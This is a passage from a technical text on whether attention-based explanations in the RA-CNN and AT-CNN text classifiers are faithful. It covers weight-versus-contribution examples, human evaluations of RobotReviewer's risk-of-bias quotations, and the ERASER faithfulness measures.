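AT-CNN's margin is also a sum of weights multiplied by own margins. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, wrote out the same sum for a network that puts attention weights on single words, and they call a word's own margin its polarity score. But in these networks the terms don't show what would happen if part of the text were missing, because the weights must add up to 1. When someone deletes sentence *j*, the softmax function shares out its weight α_j among the remaining sentences, multiplying each of their weights by 1 / (1 − α_j). The margin then falls by

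α_j (m_j − M) / (1 − α_j)

and this generally differs from α_j m_j. Its sign depends on whether the sentence's own margin is above or below the margin of the whole document.

Suppose a review has only two sentences. "The acting is superb" has an attention weight of 0.7 and an own margin of 3.8, and "The music is pleasant" has a weight of 0.3 and an own margin of 1.0. The document's margin is 2.66 + 0.30 = 2.96. Deleting the sentence about the music raises the margin to 3.8, even though that sentence is favourable and adds 0.30 to the sum. If RA-CNN gave the two sentences these same weights, the deletion would lower its margin by exactly 0.30.

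An analyst could instead set the sentence's vector to zero and keep the attention weights unchanged. That would remove exactly α_j m_j, but the weights on the remaining sentences would add up to 0.7, which AT-CNN never produces for a real document.

### High weight and high influence

In the three-sentence review, ranking the sentences by weight or by the size of their contribution gives the same order. This may often happen in real documents, because the sentence classifier and the last layer receive the same sentence vector, and strong praise tends to raise both a sentence's weight and its own margin. But the equations don't guarantee it, because the two layers have separate parameters, which the network learns at different stages and from different labels.

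A sentence weight cannot exceed 1, while an own margin has no upper limit. With the filters and weights of the earlier example, suppose "It is good" has the vector (1.2, 0.0, 0.0). Its sentence weight is 0.89 and its own margin is 2.4, so it contributes 2.15. Suppose "As the general who burns the village, he gives a superb performance" has the vector (4.0, 0.5, 2.5). Its weight is only 0.50 because the words about the village make it look like plot summary, but its own margin is 7.0, so it contributes 3.50. A program that ranks sentences by weight would display "It is good" first, even though the other sentence moved the score further.

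A sentence can even have a moderate weight and no influence. If no filter responds to it, its vector is all zeros, and the published equations give all three sentence classes a score of 0. Softmax turns these equal scores into equal probabilities, so the sentence's weight is 0.33 but its contribution is 0.

The same problem arises in transformers, which also compute weighted sums of vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) points out that a large attention weight on a very short vector adds little to the result. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) split each word's share of such a sum into the attention weight, the length of the vector relative to the result, and how closely their directions agree. They then removed the words that different measures ranked highest and recorded how much worse four language models became at predicting text. Attention weight alone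 was the least accurate measure of which words mattered. Adding length improved it, and adding direction improved it further. This suggests that weight and contribution can differ enough to matter, but it doesn't show how often RA-CNN's own rankings are wrong, because RA-CNN is a much smaller network with weights that come from human rationales.

The sentence weight does not indicate which label a sentence supports, so a displayed sentence may have counted against the decision. For example, from an unfavourable review of *The English Patient*, Zhang and colleagues' network extracted a sentence stating that "the only redeeming qualities about this film are the fine acting" of two actors and the beautiful cinematography. A person reads this as criticism because of the phrase "only redeeming qualities". But each filter covers at most five words, and some may respond to "fine acting" as praise.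 If those filters dominate, the sentence has a high p_pos and probably moves the score towards "favourable". Zhang and colleagues present the sentence as direct support for the unfavourable label, but do not report its p_pos, its p_neg or its effect on the score.

Javed and colleagues describe the same problem in images of tissue. Some healthy tissue looks like cancer, and a network may give this tissue a high attention weight because it is evidence against cancer. A map of the attention weights then highlights the healthy tissue just as it would a tumour.

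When the decision is favourable, ranking sentences by p_pos, as in the first version of the claim, would avoid showing an obvious complaint as support for it. But p_pos is the sentence classifier's estimate of how likely a person would be to say that the sentence supports the favourable label. The last layer determines whether the sentence actually raises or lowers the score, which may not match that estimate.

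### Many small weights in a long document

The claim can also fail when the top-ranked sentence has the largest contribution of all. Consider an invented trial report with 300 sentences, in which a positive margin means "low risk of bias". One sentence states that a computer generated the random sequence. It has a weight of 0.95 and an own margin of 2.0, so it adds 1.90. The other 299 sentences each have a weight of 0.08, and their own margins average −0.10. Together they add

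299 × 0.08 × (−0.10) = −2.39

The margin is −0.49, so the network rates the trial as having a high or unclear risk of bias, with a probability of 0.62. But its explanation is the sentence about the computer, which is the strongest evidence in the report for a low risk. That sentence has more influence on the decision than any other sentence, but less than all the others combined.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how the sentence weights are distributed, so it is unclear how often this happens. A weight of 0.08 is not high for an ordinary sentence and can occur with a neutral probability anywhere from 0.84 to 0.92. The assumption that the own margins lean in one direction is more doubtful. If positive and negative own margins were equally common and equally large, they would mostly cancel.

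Ordinary sentences might still lean towards one label, though. The filters' pooled values are never negative, and ordinary sentences produce many of the accidental values that Jacovi and colleagues found. If the last layer's weights for those filters slightly favour one label, every ordinary sentence pushes the score slightly towards that label, and a longer report pushes it further. Vocabulary could have a similar effect. If trials in one branch of medicine are more often poorly conducted, that field's terms help to predict the label, and they may occur in hundreds of sentences that no doctor would quote as a reason.

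This problem affects film reviews less because they are shorter. In a review of 33 sentences, 32 sentences like those in the example would subtract only 0.26 from the 1.90.

### How training changes the weights

The small weights in a trial report are probably larger than they should be, because the sentence classifier learned from balanced samples. If it is otherwise well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the true frequencies in those samples, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

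corrected p_k = p_k s_k / Σ_m p_m s_m

Here s_k is the share of class *k* among all the sentences in the full reports. In the reports on random sequence generation, people marked about 0.1 per cent of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many of these are positive rationales and how many are negative. If the split is equal, a rationale probability of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.0005 / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.999), or about 0.5 per cent, the one in 200 from the earlier example. If all the marked sentences supported the same label, the result would be about 0.9 per cent. The correction is much smaller for film reviews, where people marked about a quarter of the sentences. With an equal split, 0.9 becomes about 0.59.

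Class balancing affects the document vector as well as how people should read the weights, because the network adds up the weighted sentence vectors. The correction mostly keeps the sentences in the same order, but it changes the ratios between their weights. In the invented trial report, the displayed sentence has about 12 times the weight of an ordinary one. If its probabilities are 0.95 positive, 0.03 negative and 0.02 neutral, and those of an ordinary sentence are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88, the corrected weights are about 2.4 per cent and 0.005 per cent, a ratio of about 500. With the same own margins, the displayed sentence would outweigh the other 299 combined by more than 30 to 1. Class balancing therefore gives ordinary sentences a much larger share of the document vector than the corrected probabilities would.

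The corrected weights would not necessarily make a better classifier. The last layer and the filters would adapt to them during training, and the own margins would change. Also, the true share of relevant sentences is higher than 0.1 per cent, because Cochrane's reviewers left many of them unquoted.

Document training then changes the weights again without penalizing the network for getting rationales wrong, so the correction above is at best approximate for a finished network.

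Document training can also increase a sentence's influence without increasing its sentence weight. Suppose the sentence classifier gives a certain filter the same weight in all three classes. The filter then adds the same amount to all three scores, so it changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the sentence weight. The last layer can still give that filter a large weight. If the filter responds to the name of a director whose films did badly in the training data, a sentence with that name might have a sentence weight of 0.10 and an own margin of −20, and so contribute −2.0. A complaint with a sentence weight of 0.95 and an own margin of −1.5 would contribute −1.43. The program would display the complaint, even though the director's name did more to produce the unfavourable label.

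### Words within a sentence

The sentence weight and the sentence contribution both apply to whole sentences. When RA-CNN displays the sentence from the review of *The English Patient*, it doesn't show whether "only redeeming qualities" or "fine acting" had more effect. As with the basic CNN, an analyst can divide a contribution among the 60 numbers in the sentence vector and trace each number back to a phrase. But this division doesn't show what would happen if a phrase were removed, because the phrase affects both factors in the product r_j m_j.

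Suppose someone deletes "superb" from "The acting is superb", and the praise filter's value falls from 2.0 to 0.4, the value of the next-best phrase. The sentence's own margin falls from 3.8 to 0.6, and its weight falls from 0.98 to 0.53 because it now looks less like a rationale. Its contribution drops from 3.72 to 0.32, a loss of 3.40, compared with about 3.14 if the weight had stayed at 0.98. Because deleting a word can change both the margin and the weight, its effect has no simple formula like the one for deleting a sentence, and the analyst has to run the sentence through the network again.

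### Displaying contributions instead

These problems come mostly from using the weight as the explanation. RA-CNN permits a better one, the exact contribution of each sentence to the score, because its last layer only multiplies and adds. Many networks with attention pass the combined vector through several more layers, so their scores can't be split into an exact sum of contributions. Javed and colleagues had to change such networks so that the final layers score each image patch separately before the network adds up the results. They report accuracy similar to that of the original networks.

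RA-CNN's contributions also have an advantage over those of Javed and colleagues, whose patch weights still come from a softmax over the whole slide, so removing a patch and recomputing the weights changes the scores of the other patches. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) proposes weights that do not have to add up to 1, so that scores can be compared between slides with different numbers of patches. RA-CNN's weights do not have to add up to 1 either, which makes its contributions comparable between short and long documents.

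An experiment with artificial data in *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what contributions can add. Each set of handwritten digits was labelled by whether it contained an 8, a 9, both or neither, so the researchers knew which digits were evidence for the label and which were evidence against it. They measured how well different scores picked out both kinds, with 100 as a perfect result. In a network of the kind that Javed and colleagues designed, the contributions reached 76.8 and the attention weights 53.4. The attention weights did better at finding supporting evidence alone, 82.1 to 76.4, although these results varied by 12 to 15 points between training runs. The contributions were therefore mainly useful for finding evidence against the label, which attention weights don't mark as such.

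For the invented trial report, a display of contributions would show +1.90 next to the sentence about the computer and −2.39 for the other 299 sentences combined. The doctor could see that the rating went against the best evidence in the report and came from many small effects rather than any one sentence. The display would be faithful at the sentence level, since it shows exactly how much each sentence moved the score. But it might be less plausible than a well-chosen quotation, and it would not explain why the network responded to those 299 sentences as it did.

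In RobotReviewer, contributions would account only for RA-CNN's part of the rating, since the SVM also affects the result. For film reviews, Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the sentence with the largest weight also has the largest contribution, or how often the displayed sentences favour the label the network predicted, but anyone with the public program and data could calculate both.

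## How people have judged the explanations

A sentence that had little influence on a label can still convince a reader that the label is right. To test whether training on human rationales makes a network's displayed sentences more convincing, Strout and colleagues asked people to compare the sentences displayed by RA-CNN with those displayed by AT-CNN, which learns its sentence weights from document labels alone. Counting how many displayed sentences match human rationales would have been easier, but they argue that a passage no annotator marked can still justify the label well.

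### A vote on film reviews

Strout and colleagues trained both networks on the 1,800 annotated film reviews and tested them on 200 others. They trained each network several times and kept the most accurate version. RA-CNN labelled 90.0 per cent of the test reviews correctly and AT-CNN 88.5 per cent. The vote covered only the 166 reviews that both networks labelled correctly.

The voters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the review's label and two copies of the review in random order. One copy had RA-CNN's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted, and the other had AT-CNN's. The worker chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label, or said the two were equal. Strout and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed a control question, and accepted an answer once two of the remaining workers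 agreed on it. Three workers were enough for more than 90 per cent of the reviews.

After seeing the results, they ran a second vote to check that AT-CNN's sentences were reasonable at all, comparing them with three sentences drawn at random from the review. The table gives the percentage of reviews with each verdict.

| Comparison | First is better | Second is better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-CNN and AT-CNN | 43.47 | 20.48 | 36.14 |
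| AT-CNN and random sentences | 57.23 | 15.66 | 27.12 |

In the first vote, RA-CNN won on about 72 reviews and AT-CNN on 34, with 60 ties. If workers had no preference, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. But the result depends on a single trained version of each network, and another training run might have highlighted other sentences. The ties are also hard to interpret, because "equal" could mean that both sets of sentences were good or that both were useless.

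The two networks usually highlighted different sentences. They had no sentence in common in 33.5 per cent of the reviews, one in 43.1 per cent, two in 22.2 per cent and all three in 1.2 per cent. On average, the networks shared about 0.9 sentences per review, compared with about 0.3 if both had chosen at random from 32 sentences. They agreed on the top sentence in 18.6 per cent of the reviews.

Two examples suggest why people preferred RA-CNN's explanations. For a favourable review, RA-CNN's top sentence was "the performances are absolutely breathtaking", while AT-CNN's was about a character "bound by the limits of new york society". For an unfavourable review of a comedy, RA-CNN's top sentence was a complaint that the jokes were obvious and fell flat. AT-CNN's was a plot summary in which three friends sell drugs to raise money, and it ranked a sentence calling the film "truly awful" only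 third.

### What the vote measured

In the study by Strout and colleagues, workers compared sentences with a label, which requires no knowledge of the network, so their vote measured plausibility. The researchers describe their contribution more broadly, as measuring how useful the explanations are for understanding a model's decision.

The workers' votes could not show whether an explanation belonged to the network it was credited to. The two networks agreed on the label of every review in the vote, so if Strout and colleagues had swapped the explanations, crediting RA-CNN's sentences to AT-CNN and vice versa, the workers would have seen the same highlighted copies and cast the same votes.

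A faithful explanation could lose such a vote, as the plot summary about selling drugs illustrates. The summary gives no reason to avoid the film, but if comedies about drugs had mostly received bad reviews in the training data, AT-CNN might have learned to associate drug-dealing with bad reviews. The summary would then be a faithful explanation of a decision based on a poor reason, and workers would still be right to reject it as support for the label.

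RA-CNN also had an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. Its sentence classifier had learned from passages that a person chose as good support for a label, and the workers judged sentences by the same criterion. The vote does show that the classifier's skill at picking supporting sentences carries over to new reviews and new judges.

### Reviews that both networks got wrong

The vote left out the 34 of 200 test reviews that at least one model had mislabelled. According to the published accuracies, RA-CNN mislabelled 20 reviews and AT-CNN 23, so both mislabelled only about nine. Strout and colleagues looked at the sentences each model highlighted in these reviews. RA-CNN's sentences tended to support the wrong label, while more of AT-CNN's supported the correct one. The researchers consider the sample too small to draw a conclusion.

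If the pattern is real, RA-CNN's part in it is what we would expect if its explanations were faithful. For example, an unfavourable review may praise the cast at length before dismissing the film. If that praise led the network to label the review favourable, highlighting it correctly shows the source of the mistake. But the pattern would not prove that the explanations are faithful, because a high weight does not guarantee a large contribution to the score.

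AT-CNN's results are harder to reconcile with a faithful explanation. If it gave the most weight to a complaint but still labelled the review favourable, the network may have treated the complaint as praise. The highlighted sentence would then have influenced the label, but a reader would misunderstand how. Alternatively, the other sentences together may have outweighed the complaint, and the explanation would then omit what decided the label.

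AT-CNN's sentences might nevertheless be more useful to someone trying to catch mistakes. An editor who sorts reviews with one of these networks might read only the highlighted sentences. If RA-CNN classified an unfavourable review as favourable and highlighted three sentences of praise, the editor would have no reason to doubt it. If AT-CNN made the same mistake but highlighted a complaint, the editor would notice the mismatch and read the whole review.

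Strout and colleagues ask whether an explanation should give the best support for a decision or bring the decision into question. RA-CNN could do both, because it estimates separately how likely each sentence is to support each label. A program could show the editor the strongest sentence on each side. Strout and colleagues did not test this. Their workers saw only correct labels, so the vote does not show whether either network's sentences help people notice errors.

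### How RobotReviewer chooses its quotations

RobotReviewer made RA-CNN available to people who assess evidence for a living. Users upload clinical trial reports as PDFs. For each of four kinds of bias, the program rates the risk as either "low" or "high or unclear" and highlights sentences in the report as support. Its developers wanted it to support its ratings with quotations, as Cochrane's reviewers do.

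*Automating Biomedical Evidence Synthesis* (Marshall, Kuiper and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program combines RA-CNN with the multi-task SVM. For the rating, it averages the two models' probabilities that the risk is low. For the quotations, each model ranks all the sentences in the report, and the program merges the two rankings by a Borda count, a voting method that gives each sentence points according to its position in each ranking. The program then quotes the sentences with the most points.

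Suppose a report has 300 sentences, and a sentence gets 299 points for first place, 298 for second and so on. A sentence that RA-CNN ranks first and the SVM ranks 150th gets 299 + 150 = 449 points. A sentence that both models rank 70th gets 230 + 230 = 460 and ranks higher overall. The points also don't reflect how far apart the weights are. If RA-CNN gives its first sentence a weight of 0.95 and its second a weight of 0.10, they still differ by only one point.

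The merged ranking is therefore not the ranking either model produced, and it does not affect the rating. Suppose RA-CNN gives a trial a 0.70 probability of low risk and the SVM gives it 0.20. The average is 0.45, so RobotReviewer rates the risk as high or unclear, although RA-CNN alone would have rated it low. Readers cannot tell from the highlighted sentences that the models disagreed.

The SVM also bases its rating on much more text than the sentences it ranks highly. Marshall and colleagues explained in 2015 that it uses the words and word pairs in the full report, and counts them again if they occur in a sentence it has identified as relevant. In a sentence about randomization, for example, the word "computer" suggests a low risk of bias, but elsewhere it may mean little. Marshall and colleagues hoped that showing supporting text would ease the common worry that such programs are black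 boxes. The quotations help a reviewer check the rating against the report, but they are a poor guide to how the program arrived at it.

### A user study with prefilled answers

Soboczenski and colleagues, a group that included RobotReviewer's developers, tested the program with 41 volunteers, most of them experienced reviewers. Each volunteer assessed four trial reports drawn at random from 52. For each report, they rated the four kinds of bias and highlighted the text that justified each rating. Two of the reports came with RobotReviewer's ratings and highlights already filled in, which the volunteers could change, and the other two started blank.

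The volunteers kept 301 of the 328 suggested ratings, or about 92 per cent. They left the highlights unchanged in 202 cases (62 per cent), edited some of the text in 113 and replaced all of it in 13.

Soboczenski and colleagues also calculated the precision and recall of the suggested highlights. Precision, the share of the suggested text that volunteers kept, averaged 0.87. Recall, the share of the volunteers' final text that RobotReviewer had suggested, averaged 0.90. Volunteers produced the final text by editing the suggestions, so one who changed nothing would produce a perfect score on both measures. If the 202 untouched cases all count as 1.0, the average in the other 126 cases was about 0.66 for precision and 0.74 for recall.

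The time saved depends on how it is calculated. Reports took an average of 755 seconds with suggestions and 824 without, a saving of 8 per cent. Soboczenski and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that compares each volunteer's own times with and without suggestions, using ratios rather than seconds. This model estimated a saving of 25 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 to 38. The model's estimate is probably better for a typical reviewer, because times varied widely and a few very long sessions can dominate an average in seconds.

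The survey *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* reports a much larger time saving. In one medical review of 16 trials, people took 5,340 seconds per trial and RobotReviewer took 495, but the people assessed seven kinds of bias and the program only four.

### Why others found most quotations irrelevant

Armijo-Olivo, Craig and Campbell (2020), in *Comparing machine and human reviewers to evaluate the risk of bias*, viewed the quotations much less favourably. Two reviewers independently assessed 372 trials and agreed on a rating for each, which the researchers compared with RobotReviewer's. They judged 72.6 per cent of its supporting quotations irrelevant for blinding of participants and personnel, 70.4 per cent for blinding of outcome assessment and 54.3 per cent for allocation concealment. They advise reviewers to consult the original article whenever the quotations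 are irrelevant.

An earlier evaluation, by Marshall and colleagues in 2015, helps to explain the difference. They asked 20 experienced reviewers to rate sentences as highly relevant, somewhat relevant or not relevant to a kind of bias. The reviewers did not know whether a sentence came from the program, from a published Cochrane review or from a random place in the report. The program used only the SVM because RA-CNN did not exist yet, so the results can't be used to judge RA-CNN.

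The SVM's top sentence was highly relevant in 45.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the text that Cochrane's reviewers had quoted. With three sentences, the SVM's figure rose to 60.4 per cent, and Marshall and colleagues concluded that its text was as good as the human quotations. But only the best of the three counted, and the Cochrane reviews quoted 1.3 sentences on average, so the SVM had more than twice as many chances to include a good sentence.

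The table below compares the three evaluations. All figures are percentages, and "deleted" is the share of RobotReviewer's highlighted text that the 41 volunteers removed.

| Kind of bias | Top sentence not relevant (SVM, 2015) | None of three relevant (SVM, 2015) | Text deleted (2019) | Quotations irrelevant (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 11.1 | 7.4 | 9 | – |
| Allocation concealment | 28.0 | 12.0 | 12 | 54.3 |
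| Blinding of participants and personnel | 31.5 | 15.8 | 13 | 72.6 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 41.1 | 16.1 | 13 | 70.4 |

The 2015 and 2020 results could both be right, although they look contradictory. For blinding of participants, the SVM found at least one relevant sentence in 84.2 per cent of the reports. If it found exactly one in each of those reports, about 72 per cent of the sentences it selected were irrelevant, almost the same as Armijo-Olivo and colleagues' figure. One volunteer in the 2019 study gave a similar estimate, saying that "maybe 1 out of 3" of the highlighted sentences was relevant.

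This does not explain why the volunteers deleted only 13 per cent of the text. If two out of three sentences were irrelevant and they had kept only the relevant ones, they would have deleted about two-thirds. A likely reason is that RobotReviewer had filled in the highlights for them, so deleting a useless sentence took more effort than leaving it. Some volunteers may also have judged a doubtful sentence more generously because it was already highlighted.

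Some evidence for this comes from the study itself. Only 41 per cent of the volunteers disagreed that the suggested text was often irrelevant, and six complained that they had to delete many highlights. The 2015 raters had found the SVM's top sentence irrelevant almost four times as often for blinding of outcome assessment as for random sequence generation, but the share of text the volunteers deleted ranged only from 9 to 13 per cent across kinds of bias. If they had judged each sentence on its merits, that share would probably have varied more.

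Several volunteers raised the possibility that people might approve suggestions without much thought. One liked the suggested text "so long as it doesn't make people lazy". Soboczenski and colleagues reply that volunteers still spent more than 12 minutes on each report and edited more than a third of the highlights. This is good evidence that the volunteers read the reports but weaker evidence that they checked every sentence, because someone can read a report carefully and still leave a superfluous highlight in place.

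The trials may also have differed. RobotReviewer ranks the sentences of every report, so one sentence comes first even when the report never mentions blinding. A sample with many such reports would produce many irrelevant quotations, however good the ranking was. The 2019 study used open-access articles, which may be newer and better reported than average. The articles also came from Cochrane reviews, as RobotReviewer's training data did, and Soboczenski and colleagues do not say that they excluded articles the program had trained on.

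People also disagree about what a quotation is for. In *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022) tested RobotReviewer with six reviewers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. The less experienced reviewers did not mind extra text and liked the quotations because they showed where in the article to look. Some of the experienced reviewers expected the whole quotation to be relevant and found the extra text distracting. A sentence near the right paragraph could therefore satisfy the less experienced reviewers but seem irrelevant to some of the experienced ones.

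Anyone could use the public 2019 data to test the effect of prefilled highlights, because the volunteers who started with blank reports also highlighted the text that justified their ratings. If RobotReviewer's highlights match those passages much less closely than the edited versions, the prefilled answers made the program look better than it was.

### Whether reviewers accept the ratings too readily

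Hirt, Meichlinger and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison of ratings in *Agreement in Risk of Bias Assessment Between RobotReviewer and Human Reviewers*. They ran RobotReviewer on 190 trials from Cochrane reviews about nursing and compared its ratings with those the Cochrane reviewers had already published, so the program could not have influenced the human ratings. They did not assess the quotations but have published them for others to examine.

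They report percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Kind of bias | Agreement (per cent) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 78 | 0.52 |
| Allocation concealment | 80 | 0.60 |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 87 | 0.43 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 50 | 0.04 |

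RobotReviewer's percentage agreement with the Cochrane reviewers was highest for blinding of participants, but the kappa was only moderate. Nurses and patients usually know which treatment they are giving or receiving, so the Cochrane reviewers rated about 86 per cent of the trials as high or unclear risk. A program that gave every trial that rating would have agreed with them about as often as RobotReviewer did. For blinding of outcome assessment, RobotReviewer's agreement was no better than chance. When it rated the risk low, the Cochrane reviewers had also rated it low only a quarter of the time.

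Armijo-Olivo and colleagues also found the best agreement for random sequence generation, with a kappa of 0.62. Their conference abstract, *How is the agreement between machine and humans?*, gives 0.41 for allocation concealment and 0.23 for blinding of outcome assessment. For blinding of participants, the abstract gives 0.06 and the later article gives −0.06, both of which mean almost no agreement beyond chance. The abstract advises against using RobotReviewer on its own as either of the two reviewers who normally assess a trial.

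In their results, agreement was lowest where the most quotations were irrelevant. A report that contains little information about blinding would cause both problems, because it has nothing relevant to quote and leaves both people and programs guessing about the rating. The program's bad ratings may therefore not have come from relying on bad sentences.

In Jardim and colleagues' study, reviewers saw RobotReviewer's rating before giving their own, but did not work from prefilled answers. They accepted 83 per cent of its ratings across 26 trials, while their final joint decisions matched 81 per cent of the individual reviewers' ratings. This comparison slightly favours RobotReviewer because reviewers could change each other's ratings from "unclear" to "high", which the program treats as one category. Of the 27 corrections to RobotReviewer, 13 concerned blinding of outcome assessment.

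For that kind of bias, agreement was 50 per cent in the nursing study, where the human ratings came first. It was about 68 per cent in Norway, where reviewers saw the program's rating beforehand, and 91 per cent in the 2019 study, where the program had already entered its rating. The trials and reviewers also differed, so the suggestions may not have caused the whole increase. But the 2019 volunteers changed only 7 of 82 ratings on a question where the program otherwise performs badly, which suggests many deferred to it.

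Deferring to the program does not necessarily make the final assessments much worse. *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) describes a randomized trial within ordinary medical reviews. For each of 145 studies, one of the two reviewers, chosen at random, received a form prefilled by RobotReviewer. With the prefilled form, 88.8 per cent of assessments were accurate, compared with 90.2 per cent without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.3 points worse to 6.5 points better. The prefilled form saved 1.4 minutes on average, but the data were also compatible with a small loss of time. Only 7 of the 15 teams that joined the trial finished it.

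The trial took place in Covidence, a website for producing systematic reviews. An earlier conference abstract by Arno, Elliott and colleagues, *The effect of incorporating RobotReviewer suggestions into risk-of-bias assessments conducted within Covidence*, described a similar experiment. Two of these five researchers, Marshall and Wallace, had developed RobotReviewer. The program's developers have been involved in several of its evaluations, though other groups conducted the Norwegian and nursing studies.

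Jardim and colleagues had a different kind of stake, since part of their job was to encourage co-workers to use machine learning. They acknowledge that reviewers may have been polite about RobotReviewer in group discussions. Even so, the reviewers said that when it was wrong, "it was really off". The counts did not support this, since reviewers never rejected most of RobotReviewer's ratings for a trial, though they sometimes rejected most of a colleague's.

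People can also use the ratings without reading any quotations. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* applied RobotReviewer automatically to all of them to study how research had changed since 1966. In earlier comparisons cited in the paper, two people agreed on 79 per cent of ratings on average, while a person and RobotReviewer agreed on 65 per cent. Nobody could check the quotations for that many trials, so plausible quotations would not have prevented errors in the ratings.

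### Language models take over the task

Cochrane has since introduced a revised method, RoB 2, in which reviewers answer specific questions about each trial and derive the rating from the answers. In 2022 Jardim and colleagues noted that RobotReviewer had not been adapted to it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mostly turned to large language models for this work. A typical program divides the trial report into passages, searches for those that seem relevant to a question, and gives them to a language model, which answers the question. The reviewer sees the answer with the supporting passages.

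Such a program needs no training on human rationales, and it can explain in ordinary sentences why a passage supports a rating. A reviewer can easily check that a quoted sentence occurs in the report. But the program may have received several passages, and its answer may depend on one it does not mention, or on what it learned in training about similar trials.

Much of the testing still concerns whether people and programs give the same answers. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk of Bias Assessments for Supporting Systematic Reviews*, Lunan, Thurairajah and colleagues set out to test RoB 2 assessments made with AI in a review of treatments for movement disorders. Their measures of consistency include accuracy and recall.

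Lai, Ge and colleagues tested language models on bias assessment in 2024, using Cochrane's older, widely used method. They made a more ambitious claim for the models' explanations, according to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials: reviewers who check a model's reasons can correct nearly all of its errors. That would be valuable even if the reasons were unfaithful, because an expert who sees a bad reason knows to look again. The check fails when a model supports a wrong rating with a relevant and convincing passage, as RA-CNN seems to have done with some of the film reviews it mislabelled.

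## Testing whether text explanations reflect the decision

A test of faithfulness shouldn't depend on what people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to keep human judgement of explanations out of such tests. Anyone who understood a model well enough to say whether its explanation was faithful wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with human rationales doesn't test faithfulness either, because a human rationale shows what a person thinks should decide the label. A faithful explanation of a model's mistake has to show what led to it, which may be something no person would mark.

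The argument is stronger for a network that learned from human rationales. RA-CNN's first training stage trains the sentence classifier to find the sentences that people mark. If its top sentences in new reviews match human rationales, that stage worked, but the match is no evidence about the last layer, which produces the label. Swapping the last layer's "favourable" and "unfavourable" weights in a trained RA-CNN would reverse the label it gives every review. The sentence weights don't depend on the last layer, so neither they nor their agreement with human rationales would change.

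Jacovi and Goldberg list the crowd-worker study of RA-CNN among works in which a separate component learns from people's explanations to justify decisions, with no guarantee that its justifications are faithful. This is not quite fair to RA-CNN, which uses its sentence weights to calculate the label. But they also warn against trusting a model because its design looks transparent, and call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Zhang and colleagues make such a claim when they use the phrase "by construction".

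Researchers cannot test faithfulness by measuring whether an explanation helps its users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its label is right and random punctuation marks when its label is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation and make better decisions as a result, although neither reflects how the program chose the label.

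### Removing the rationale, or everything else

Most tests of faithfulness change the text and watch what happens to the prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two such measures together with seven datasets that contain human rationales, including the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues. One measure removes the model's rationale from the text, and the other removes everything else:

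comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here *x* is the full text, *r* is the rationale the model displays, and *m* is the probability the model gives to the label it chose for the full text. All three calculations use that label even if it is wrong, so the test doesn't depend on the correct answer.

A high comprehensiveness score means the model's confidence fell sharply when the rationale was removed. A low sufficiency score is better, despite the name, because it means the model was about as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text. Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is measured on texts with the rationale removed, the same kind of contrast copy that Zaidan and colleagues used for training in 2007.

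Two earlier examples show how the measures work. In the three-sentence film review, RA-CNN displays "The acting is superb" and labels the review favourable. In the invented 300-sentence trial report, it displays the sentence about the computer but rates the risk of bias as high or unclear.

| | Film review | Trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen label, full text | 0.94 | 0.62 |
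| Without the displayed sentence | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Displayed sentence alone | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| Sufficiency | −0.04 | 0.49 |

The film review scores well on both measures, while the trial report scores badly, which is correct because its displayed sentence counted against the rating.

In RA-CNN, nobody has to run the network again to get these numbers. Because the margin is a sum of sentence contributions, they follow from C, the total contribution of the displayed sentences towards the chosen label, and |M|, the size of the document's margin. If σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−z), then

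comprehensiveness = σ(|M|) − σ(|M| − C)

sufficiency = σ(|M|) − σ(C)

Both scores improve as C grows, so for any fixed number of displayed sentences, the best choice is the sentences that contribute most towards the chosen label. Ranking sentences by weight can match this result but not beat it.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to networks that score single words. They ranked the words of each text in three ways. The first used the network's attention weights, and the second used gradients, which show how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. The third used LIME, a program that deletes words in many random combinations, records the predictions, and fits a simple model to them. For each ranking, they removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. They used the same percentages to calculate average sufficiency. They also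 scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how well it placed the words people had marked above the other words.

The table gives the results for film reviews and for clinical trial reports, where the task was to say whether a treatment had increased, decreased or not significantly changed an outcome.

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
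| Films: gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Films: LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Films: random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Trials: attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| Trials: gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| Trials: LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Trials: random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

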